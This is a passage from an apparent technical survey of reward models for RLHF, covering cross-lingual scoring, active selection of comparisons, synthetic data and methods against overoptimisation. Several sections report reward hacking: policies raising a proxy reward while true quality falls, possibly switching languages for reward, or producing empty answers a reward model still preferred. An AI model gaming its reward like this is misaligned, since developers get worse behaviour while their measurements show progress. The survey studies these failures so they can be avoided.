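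Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model scores the same answer consistently across languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four prompted language models the same questions and answers in those 23 languages. The less web text a language had, the higher the reward models tended to score its answers (a rank correlation of −0.81). An earlier Llama-based Skywork model ordered 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones correctly, but with one cut-off for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a question that assumed free speech leads to hate speech, it ranked the two answers correctly in both languages, but the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

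Comparing answers to the same question doesn't determine their absolute scores, because adding a constant to all of them leaves the comparisons unchanged. If annotators only compare Ukrainian answers with other Ukrainian answers, their labels don't determine how the Ukrainian scores should line up with the English ones. This doesn't affect a developer's choice between two Ukrainian answers to one question, but it matters for a safety filter with a single cut-off. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a policy might learn to raise its reward by switching languages. A developer can check whether scores differ between languages by scoring translations of the same answers, which requires no new preference labels.

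Setting a separate cut-off for each language helps only if the system identifies the language correctly. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English text, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of these prompts as English. The share of answers that passed then rose from 50% to 75%. Translated tests hold the content constant, but they leave out questions that people would ask only in their own language.

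### From test accuracy to trained policies

A reward model that does well on a fixed test may still produce a bad policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The correlation between a model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices was 0.87. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites a study in which the correlation for tests such as the original RewardBench ranged from −0.4 to 0.4.

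The results of reinforcement learning were harder to predict from benchmark scores. When Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models, those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results, provided that they suited the policy. Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. They came from a different starting model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts than those used to train it. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of using the published model directly.

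Two reward models can also make the same choices for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. They scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even though its reward kept rising. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a reward model might prefer a sympathetic answer because it has bullet points, and the policy would then learn to write bullet points.

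Those two models also differ in other ways, but Lai and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting points with and without a requirement that their reasons match the reference. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the requirement lowered the share of correct choices with mismatched reasons on HelpSteer3 from 46.9% to 29.2%, while accuracy hardly changed (76.3% compared with 75.5%). Lai and colleagues report that policies trained with the stricter reward models were consistently better, which supports their explanation. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them, which may favour models that reason as it does.

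An accurate reward model can also give the policy little to learn from. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge of science answers that did well on a fixed test. During training, it gave nearly identical scores to the policy's four answers in each group, so the policy had almost no indication of which was better. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave scores that differed more, and training with it produced the best policy. The comparison used only eight groups of answers per judge and evaluated the policies on only 100 questions.

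In all these cases, the fixed test contained different answers from those the reward model had to score during the policy's training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on such a test can mislead for this reason, and measures accuracy on the policy's training prompts instead. A developer can do something similar by adding a stratum of the current policy's answers to the stratified test and replacing them as training proceeds. In the running example, a policy trained on a caution weight of 1.10 would soon write answers with several units of caution, but the answers in each of the 404 original comparisons differ by at most one unit.

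## Choosing which new comparisons to collect

In the running example, a developer who can collect 20 more comparisons should use them on caution. If three people in four again choose the more cautious answer, the standard error of w_B falls from 1.15 to 0.47. Twenty more comparisons on detail would leave the standard error of w_A at 0.10. Gaps are harder to spot in a model with thousands of features, so developers use selection rules to score many candidate pairs and send the highest-scoring ones to annotators. This is called active learning.

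### Uncertain labels and informative labels

The simplest rule picks the pairs whose labels are hardest to predict, those with a predicted probability near 50%. In the running example, this rule favours detail over caution, and it would probably do so again after 20 more labels. It would also keep choosing pairs of garbled answers, because annotators can only guess between them and the prediction stays near 50%.

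Expected information gain is a better rule. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which takes the rule from earlier work by Bıyık and colleagues, defines it as the mutual information between the label and the reward model's parameters. It equals

H(average of p) − average of H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of a choice with probability p, and both averages run over the plausible weights. The first term is the total uncertainty about the label, and the second is the part that would remain if we knew the weights. One more label is worth about 0.002 bits for detail and 0.08 bits for caution.

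The selection rule gives a pair of garbled answers a score of zero if every plausible set of weights predicts a 50% chance that annotators will prefer either one. But a reward model fitted only to readable answers may be very uncertain about the rewards of garbled ones. The rule then ranks these pairs highly, and the annotators' guesses distort the weights. Letting annotators skip pairs they can't understand avoids this distortion.

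The rule also counts information about every weight, whether or not anyone needs it. In the example, a feature with no labels, such as semicolon use, would come first, at about 0.13 bits. Labels on caution would also be wasted for the help desk, because its answers hardly vary in caution.

### Designing comparisons around feature differences

Optimal experimental design is a branch of statistics for choosing measurements that make the estimated weights as precise as possible. Each comparison adds p(1 − p) × zzᵀ to the information about the weights, where p is the probability that the first answer is preferred and z is the difference between the two answers' features. From a general version of this formula, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (*PILAF*, 2025) conclude that a useful pair has answers of similar quality but very different features.

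These two aims can conflict. With w_B at 1.10, comparing no caution with one unit adds 0.19 to the information about w_B. Comparing none with two units adds 0.36 because the features differ more. Comparing none with five adds only 0.10 because nearly everyone would make the same choice. Comparing an extra unit of caution with an extra unit of detail adds 0.22, and would also test the so far unchecked prediction that two in three people would prefer the caution.

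Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, turn this approach into a simple rule. For each question, they find the two answers whose score gap has the largest uncertainty u, then label the pair with the largest u overall. They prove that the loss on the worst question shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of labels.

Das and colleagues also construct a case in which choosing questions at random fails. Every question but one compares answers that differ only in a first feature. On the remaining question, the better answer has less of the first feature and more of a second. With 100,000 questions and 1,000 random labels, there is at least a 98% chance that the labels miss this question and all favour answers with more of the first feature. The fitted model gives the second feature no weight and picks the wrong answer to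 the missed question. Das and colleagues measure the loss on the worst question, however rarely anyone asks it, so this result matters more if the missed question is a dangerous medical one than if it is an obscure one about software.

Their rule can also collect too many labels in a region where data are sparse. In the example, it would collect about 500 labels on caution before returning to detail, even for the help desk. A design that minimises the average squared error on the target distribution avoids this. For a health service whose comparisons are half about caution and half about detail, 20 labels on caution reduce that error about 2,000 times as much as 20 on detail. For a help desk that never varies caution, labels on caution don't reduce the error at all.

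These calculations treat the reward model as roughly linear near its current weights. Liu and colleagues warn that researchers haven't fully studied how accurate this approximation is for deep networks. They also point out that a developer can choose annotators as well as pairs, selecting people whose expertise makes their labels most informative. For the health service, 20 labels from nurses may improve the model more than 20 from the general public.

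### Labelling what the policy now produces

Another approach samples both answers from the current policy. As training changes the policy, new labels cover the answers it now gives, which addresses the shift that makes old comparisons unreliable. The method aims for accuracy on those answers, so it wastes labels when the two answers are nearly the same.

Strong optimisation makes this likely. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's answers contain an extra unit of caution, and the developer trains the policy with w_B = 1.10 and β = 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of that extra unit by about 59,000, so 99.8% of the new answers contain it. Only about one pair of new answers in 300 then differs in caution, so if people are actually indifferent to caution, the developer will rarely collect comparisons that could show this.

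PILAF, Feng and colleagues' method, widens the spread slightly. Half the time it draws both answers from the current policy. Otherwise it draws one from a version that has moved further from the reference policy and the other from a version that has moved back towards it. In the example, one of these versions multiplies the odds of extra caution by 3 and the other divides them by 3, so about one pair in 220 differs in caution. Hybrid sampling, which is Feng and colleagues' term for drawing one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, would make 99% of pairs differ in caution.

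Feng and colleagues compared these methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with questions from HH-RLHF. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. They used a Skywork reward model both as the annotator and to evaluate the results. The table gives the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, so higher is better.

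| How the two answers were drawn | New labels after each pass through the questions | New labels at every training step |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8, by the policy's own estimate | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

In the first setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, and so with fewer labels. Writing each pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as with ordinary sampling. These results are averages over ordinary questions, so they don't show which method would best expose a mistaken weight on caution. A developer worried about that could reserve part of the budget for hybrid pairs.

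### Does selection beat random choice?

Early results for active selection were encouraging. Cercola and colleagues used the Laplace approximation to choose pairs for a reward model with 70 million parameters. Their method picks a promising answer, then a rival chosen for its strength, for how uncertain its chance of winning is, or for a balance of both. With 1,400 comparisons, the best setting reached 59.7% accuracy, against 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. With 3,500, it reached 63.5% against 54.9%, but in a single run.

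It isn't clear that uncertainty produced these gains. In the larger experiment, the best setting ignored the uncertainty of the match-up and favoured strong rivals, while the setting that relied on that uncertainty alone scored 58.7%. The random baseline also did slightly worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, which suggests a lot of noise in the results.

Das and colleagues report larger savings. On film reviews, where a program labelled the more positive text as better, 250 selected comparisons produced a more accurate reward model than 2,000 random ones. A policy trained with 500 selected comparisons beat one trained with 2,000 random ones 60% of the time. On HH-RLHF, the policy trained with selected comparisons also won 60% of the time when both methods had 2,000 labels. But Das and colleagues expected hard cases to hurt random selection and had filled the HH-RLHF pool with them,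 so that 4,500 of its 8,000 pairs were close to ties.

A broader comparison, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable to choosing comparisons by uncertainty. The researchers had 30 open language models answer about 60,000 questions, tested nine ways of choosing two answers to each, and used a language model to judge the answers. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows how much seven of the methods improved on the starting model, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

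| Pair chosen for each question | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that may each be the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| A strong answer and its toughest rival (MaxMinLCB) | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| One answer that may be the best and one that may be the worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
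| Largest gap on optimistic assumptions (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large and a small Qwen model's answers, unlabelled (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For training policies, choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than choosing at random. The two methods that select pairs with large gaps in quality did far better, and training on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs worked better than training on 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a clear difference in quality gives DPO a less noisy signal than a choice between two good answers.

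This result concerns a different goal from the advice to compare answers of similar quality, which it seems to contradict. DeltaQwen collects no judgements and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model, so a dataset can improve a policy without containing much information about preferences. A developer trying to learn what people want where data are sparse should give more weight to the last column. There, random selection was hard to beat, selecting by uncertainty gave a gain too small to separate from noise, and the large-gap methods helped moderately. Selection also saved less data, since reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the original dataset.

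*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection over random selection when one policy wrote all the candidate answers. The active rule chose the questions on which the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in estimated reward. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, 10,000 comparisons per setting and three random seeds. When GPT-5 supplied the labels for the largest model, the policy trained on randomly selected comparisons beat the starting model 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the policy trained on actively selected ones. Active selection also made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long.

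In some unstable runs, the rule seemed to protect the model from collapse. With one small model, random selection lowered accuracy on general tests by about 10 points on average, because some seeds collapsed, while active selection left it unchanged. But in another setting, the model collapsed only under active selection, so even this benefit is uncertain. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule. A likely reason for the contrast with Melikidze and colleagues is that answers from 30 different models vary much more in quality than answers from one policy, so there is more to gain from choosing among them.

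Together with Gleave and Irving's earlier null result, these experiments give little reason to expect uncertainty-based selection to improve average performance. They don't separately test thin regions, where the running example suggests that targeted labels matter most. They also use programs as annotators, which don't get tired or confused by difficult pairs but can make other kinds of mistakes. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, the policy eventually produced only empty answers, and the reward model still preferred these to the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time.

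A sensible compromise is to collect some labels on random pairs from the target distribution, which protect against mistakes in the selection rule, and to use the rest for known gaps such as caution. The developer should record which labels came from random pairs, because accuracy on the selected pairs alone is a poor measure of accuracy on the target distribution.

### Synthetic comparisons

A developer can also generate comparisons instead of collecting them. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) introduces LENS, a method that does this without writing new text. LENS takes the features that a language model computes for each answer and trains a small network, called a variational autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct them. It then adds random noise to the compressed versions, reconstructs the features and gives each synthetic pair the same label as the original pair.

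Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 real comparisons, had the resulting reward models choose the best of 16 answers, and scored the choices with a separate reward model.

| Training data | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real comparisons | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Expanded to 2 times the size | 1.86 | 1.25 |
| Expanded to 4 times the size | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| Expanded to 8 times the size | 2.20 | 1.48 |

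These substantial gains depend on how the noise is added. Adding it directly to the features hardly changed the score on HH-RLHF (1.46 at eight times the size), and drawing new features from a simple normal distribution lowered it to 0.94.

But LENS adds no new information about people's preferences, because it computes the synthetic pairs from the original comparisons, the language model's features and random noise. It assumes that small changes to an answer's compressed features don't reverse a preference. Tao and colleagues prove that the reward gap in a synthetic pair is at least the original gap minus an amount that grows with the noise and the reconstruction error. The copied label may therefore be wrong when the original gap is small. It may also be wrong if the features barely distinguish 5 milligrams from 50.

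Synthetic pairs also make a model's estimates look more certain than they are. If the developer expands the four comparisons on caution to 32 with the same split, w_B stays at 1.10 but its apparent standard error falls from 1.15 to 0.41. With the standard normal prior, the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.95, even though nobody has expressed a new preference. A developer who uses synthetic pairs should calculate uncertainty from the real labels alone and test the model only on real judgements.

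Comparisons labelled by another reward model may reflect the judgements of people missing from the developer's data. Tao and colleagues tested this approach as a baseline, using a language model to write new answers and an existing reward model to rank them. With eight times as much data, the score on HH-RLHF rose from 1.49 to 1.93. When they instead ranked answers by the probability the language model assigned to each, the score fell to 1.32. Even a good outside model can only reflect its own annotators' preferences, and it may have been trained on no more data about caution than the developer has.

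### When to stop

A developer can stop collecting labels when no plausible new labels would change the chosen option. Decision theorists apply the same idea when they calculate the expected value of more data, which is the chance that the data will change a decision times the resulting improvement.

Suppose the health service must choose between an answer with an extra unit of caution and one with an extra unit of detail. Detail wins 60% of its comparisons, so the service should choose caution only if caution wins more than 60% of its own. Caution has won 3 of 4 so far, so the service would currently choose it. If caution wins 11 or fewer of the next 20, its overall win rate will fall below 60% and the service should choose detail instead. With a uniform prior on caution's true win rate, the chance of this is 31%, so the 20 new labels are worth buying unless the choice hardly matters.

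If caution wins 15 of those 20, it has won 18 of 24. Another 20 labels would then have only a 1.6% chance of reversing the choice, and even an unlimited number would have only about a 7% chance. Whether to collect more depends on the cost of the labels and how much harm the wrong choice would do.

The developer should consider the largest batch of labels they could afford, not just the next label. With 3 wins out of 4, one more loss would make the share exactly 60%, a tie, so looking only one label ahead would suggest stopping. For the choice between more detail and no change, by contrast, the next 20 labels could not change the result, because more than 80 people in a row would have to reject the extra detail before it lost its majority.

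For a neural reward model, the developer can simulate this check. They draw plausible weights for the last layer, use them to label the next batch, refit the layer and count how many of the model's choices on the target questions change. Repeating this many times shows how often a new batch would change those choices. Changes between nearly equal answers don't justify collecting more comparisons, because either choice would do. The developer should count changes separately for each stratum of the earlier test.

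The simulated labels come from the fitted model, so the developer should repeat the check with the alternative models used for refitting. In the running example, the linear model and the Gaussian process make different predictions about whether people prefer five units of caution to one. More comparisons between zero and one unit could reduce the uncertainty in both models' predictions without making those predictions agree. Twenty comparisons between one unit and five would distinguish between the models, because the linear model predicts about 18 wins for the more cautious answer and the Gaussian process predicts about 9.

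## Acting on inferred preferences without relying on thin regions

Developers often have to use a reward model before they can afford the labels that would fill the gaps in its training data. If they train a policy to score as high as possible, its answers usually get better at first and then worse, while the score keeps rising. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for raising the score past the point where true quality starts to fall.

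### Rising scores and falling quality

Tracking a policy's true quality throughout training would take a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

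They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The KL divergence is d², so the gain disappears at 4 and 7.4 times the divergence at the peak, respectively.

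The same divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling produces a divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for a similar gain. Larger proxies and more labels led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, whatever their size.

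Newer models still have the problem. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the gold model and three proxies of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Most of the standard methods they tried overoptimised. The failure described earlier, which Lai and colleagues reported in 2026, involved a 32-billion-parameter reward model.

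Dai and colleagues also connected the decline to thin regions. They called an answer unsupported if it contained a token that would not have appeared at that point in the reward model's training data. When they compared new answers with the initial policy's answers, the proxy agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time for supported answers and 58.1% for unsupported ones. The share of unsupported answers grew as training went on.

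### Why pessimism needs less coverage

Pessimism means scoring an option below its estimated reward, by an amount that grows with the uncertainty. Its main theoretical advantage follows from a short argument. Suppose a developer's estimate of each policy's value is wrong by at most u, where u is small for policies the data cover well and large for others. The developer would like to match some good policy.

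A greedy developer picks the policy with the highest estimate. In the worst case, the estimate is u too low for the good policy and u too high for the chosen one, so the guarantee is

value of chosen policy ≥ value of good policy − u(good) − u(chosen).

The last term is the problem, because optimisation tends to find policies whose estimates are far too high. A pessimistic developer instead picks the policy with the highest estimate minus u. The chosen policy is worth at least this reduced estimate, and the reduced estimate is at least as high as the good policy's, so

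value of chosen policy ≥ value of good policy − 2 × u(good).

The result no longer depends on uncertainty about the chosen policy, so the data need to cover only one good policy well, however poorly they cover the bad ones.

Zhu, Jiao and Jordan proved a result of this kind for preference data in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Their pessimistic method collects all the weights that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting ones, then scores each policy using the least favourable of these weights. They constructed a problem with four options in which picking the option that scores highest under the maximum-likelihood weights loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons.

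Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the analysis to training with a KL penalty. They argue that standard methods need all-policy coverage to guarantee finding the best policy, and that such coverage is hardly possible because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

The guarantee is still much weaker for some policies than for others. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on the loss proportional to (C² + 1)/√N, where C is the concentrability coefficient from earlier and N is the number of comparisons. In the running example, C² + 1 is about 2 for a policy that adds a unit of detail and 102 for one that adds a unit of caution. Guaranteeing an equally small loss relative to the cautious policy would take about 2,600 times as many comparisons,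 in the same mix. The proof also assumes that the model can represent the true reward.

### How large the penalty should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from a game against an adversary. Let p be the distribution of an answer's plausible rewards. The adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q but must pay β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

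effective reward = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q‖p)}.

The adversary's best choice shifts probability towards low rewards. It is Q(r) = p(r) × e^(−r/β)/Z, where Z = E_p[e^(−r/β)] makes the probabilities add up to one. The logarithm of Q/p is then −r/β − log Z, so the KL term equals −E_Q[r] − β log Z. The average reward cancels out, which leaves

effective reward = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

If p has mean μ, variance σ² and third central moment κ₃, the expression expands to

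μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Three rules that developers already used for ensembles are special cases. As β grows, the adversary can change less and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the effective reward approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. Keeping only the first two terms gives the rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance, and this rule is exact when p is a normal distribution.

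For example, suppose eight of the ten members of an ensemble score an answer 3 and the other two score it −1. The mean score is 2.2 and the lowest is −1.

| β | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −12.0 |

With strong regularisation, the choice of rule hardly matters. At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a score far below that of any member. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify this. At β = 1, the rule isn't pessimistic enough, because it doesn't account for the disagreement being all on the low side. They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, since such ensembles estimate the higher-order terms poorly. With five members, even the estimated variance has a typical relative error of 71%.

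In the running example, suppose a policy can add either three units of detail or three units of caution to its answers, and β = 1. The calculation uses the standard errors without a prior and treats the uncertainty as normally distributed.

| | Three units of detail | Three units of caution |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain | 1.22 | 3.30 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 12 |
| Penalty (half the variance) | 0.05 | 6 |
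| Pessimistic score | 1.17 | −2.70 |

The penalty reverses the choice. Training multiplies the odds of the extra caution by 27 without the penalty and divides them by about 15 with it. The factor by which training multiplies the odds of detail falls only from 3.4 to 3.2.

For a single unit, caution still has a slightly higher pessimistic score than detail, 0.43 compared with 0.40. The estimated gain grows in proportion to the number of units, but the penalty grows with the square of that number. The pessimistic score for caution therefore peaks at about 0.8 units and becomes negative above 1.6. A policy trained on this score would add a little caution and then stop, whereas the original score rewards every additional unit equally.

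The size of the penalty depends on how two βs are set. One limits how far the policy may move, and the other limits how far the adversary may distort the rewards. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity, an assumption a developer could reasonably reject, and suggest multiplying the second by a constant to get more or less pessimism. They also show that a common Bayesian treatment of the same uncertainty, without an adversary, changes the sign of the penalty, which would raise the score for three units of caution to 9.30. The case for pessimism therefore rests on both uncertainty and the developer's judgement that overrating an answer is worse than underrating it. That judgement is plausible when training will push a policy towards overrated answers.

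### KL penalties and ensembles

The ordinary KL penalty also limits overoptimisation, but it uses distance from the reference policy as a stand-in for uncertainty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty didn't raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance, and it had about the same effect as stopping training early.

A policy can also have a small average divergence from the reference policy while making some answers far more likely. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy with a KL divergence of ε may give an answer up to e^(ε/q) times its reference probability, where q is the answer's new probability. A policy could thus produce an answer 1% of the time, e^100 times as often as the reference policy did, with a KL divergence of only about 1. If the reward model greatly overrates that answer, a modest KL penalty won't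 prevent this.

Ensembles estimate the uncertainty more directly. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) introduced the three rules above and tested them with a gold model and deliberately noisy labels. The worst-case and variance rules nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and improved the final gold score by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, these rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

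Later results were less favourable. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it, and that they helped more when their members were pretrained separately than when they came from one pretrained model. Taking the lowest score sometimes did worse than taking the mean. Hahami and colleagues attribute this to the information that the minimum discards. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, policies trained with an ensemble of four reward models still overoptimised under both pessimistic rules. Errors shared by all the members are a likely reason.

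In the running example, the result depends heavily on the uncertainty estimate. The next table applies the same penalty, again with β = 1 and three extra units, to some estimates from the earlier comparison of uncertainty methods. All use a standard normal prior or an equivalent penalty, which lowers the estimated gain from caution to 1.5.

| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Detail | Caution | Preferred option |
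|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with different random starts | 1.2 | 1.5 | Caution |
| Dropout of 10% of features | 1.1 | 1.4 | Caution |
| Ensemble with resampled labels | 1.2 | 0.6 | Detail |
| Laplace approximation | 1.2 | −0.8 | Detail |

The penalty changes almost nothing with the first two estimates, even though four labels are no more informative than before. A developer who sees a pessimistic method in use might wrongly conclude that it has dealt with the thin region.

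### Avoiding unsupported answers

A developer can try to keep the policy to responses that the data cover, instead of subtracting a penalty from every score. Dai and colleagues do this with behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). Their reward model keeps the language model's original output layer and adds another that produces the score. They train the original layer to predict the next token in the preference dataset, so it estimates which continuations appear in the reward model's training data.

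During reinforcement learning, a second network called the value function estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will receive. BSPO gives any continuation with an unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the other values unchanged. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version improves steadily until it reaches the best policy within the support. They contrast BSPO with KL penalties and ensembles, which also change the scores of familiar answers.

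In their experiments, the gold score kept rising with BSPO for all three proxies, and the number of unsupported tokens per answer stayed low. BSPO also avoided overoptimisation at KL divergences where policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty had already got worse. This supports their claim that the region where a reward model is reliable isn't simply the set of policies within some KL distance of the initial one. But the gold model's labels are more consistent than people's, and the researchers acknowledge that unfamiliar questions need separate study, because the data may contain no supported answer to them.

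The bigger limitation for thin regions is that an answer can be supported even when its score is based on hardly any labels. Sentences urging the user to see a professional occur in the running example's data, so BSPO needn't restrict them, even though the weight on caution comes from only four choices. Similarly, "5 milligrams" and "50 milligrams" may both be familiar continuations even if nobody has compared them in the same answer. The method also needs a probability cut-off in practice, because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability.

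Robots can use a similar precaution with hand-written rewards. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward on maps without lava and never considers how much to penalize lava. On a new map, a robot that takes the reward literally may cross lava because that is the shortest route.

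Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the maps they had in mind. It therefore models the probability that a designer writes a particular reward as rising exponentially with the true reward a robot would earn by following it on those maps. Lava never appears on those maps, so the written reward provides no evidence about how bad lava is, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

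The robot then samples many plausible rewards and chooses the route that does best under the least favourable of them. Some of these rewards make lava disastrous, so the robot goes around it. In the simulations, it crossed lava much less often than a robot that followed the written reward. The robot has to measure each reward relative to a common baseline, as with preference data.

### Making the training itself pessimistic

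Xu and colleagues build pessimism into the reward model with a method called PET. After ordinary fitting, they continue to train the reward model to predict the recorded comparisons well while also reducing the gap between its scores for the best-of-n answers it selects and its scores for a reference policy's answers. This lowers the scores of the answers that the model currently scores highest, unless the comparisons support those scores.

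In the running example, suppose the selected answers contain one more unit of each feature than the reference answers, and the method gives the score gap the same weight as the log-likelihood of one comparison. Reducing the gap then has the same effect on each fitted weight as changing one person's vote. The weight on detail falls from 0.41 to 0.40, and the weight on caution falls from 1.10 to 0. The method has the largest effect where labels are scarce, even though it never calculates an uncertainty.

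Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using language models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often each policy's summaries were better than those written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | Final KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
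| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a very poor policy, while the pessimistic one produced the best in the table. That policy was far from the reference, so distance alone evidently doesn't ruin a policy. But it beat the standard combination in the first row by only 0.6 points, and the experiment used small models and an automated judge. The result shows that pessimism can replace the KL penalty in this task, but gives little evidence that it produces better summaries. On a film-review task with a known true reward, the gain was larger (98.3% positive reviews, compared with 91.8% for standard training).

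POWER-DL, the method Rashidinejad and Tian propose, addresses two opposite errors. The first, described earlier, occurs when a poor, rarely compared option wins by chance. The second occurs when a good option that is rare in the data loses by chance. Several standard methods then make a model worse, even if it started out as the best one available. In the case Rashidinejad and Tian construct, the probability of this is at least about 10%, and the model's true reward falls by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

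POWER, the first part of the method, trains the policy against the least favourable reward consistent with the data. It solves the paper's example of the first error but still loses more than 0.2 in the example of the second. The second part, dynamic labels, gradually adjusts each label towards the value at which it would stop changing the model. The label for a rarely compared pair reaches that value before the model has changed much, so the model keeps its initial preference. For a frequently compared pair, the model has time to learn the observed win rate.

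This distinction depends on a pair's share of the comparisons. The theorem would treat 4,000 comparisons about caution out of 404,000 the same as 4 out of 404, even though 4,000 labels are plenty. The theorem also applies to each pair separately, whereas in real datasets most pairs of answers appear only once.

The benchmark results are good but don't isolate the effect on thin regions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on about 7,000 comparisons had a length-corrected win rate of 18.5% against GPT-4-Turbo. The rate was 29.6% with POWER and 31.5% with POWER-DL. SimPO, which like DPO doesn't use pessimism, reached 25.4%. It shares POWER's adjustment for answer length, so some of POWER's gain may come from that adjustment. POWER-DL was the best method on most measures, but not all.

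Pan and colleagues use their reward intervals to change how much each answer influences training. They modify a widely used method in which the policy writes a group of answers to each question. Training then encourages or discourages each answer according to how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's mean. In their example, a padded answer that breaks the instructions scores 20 and a concise, helpful one scores 8. The group's mean is 9, so training strongly encourages the padded answer (+1.66) and slightly discourages the helpful one (−0.15).

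Their correction multiplies each answer's result by

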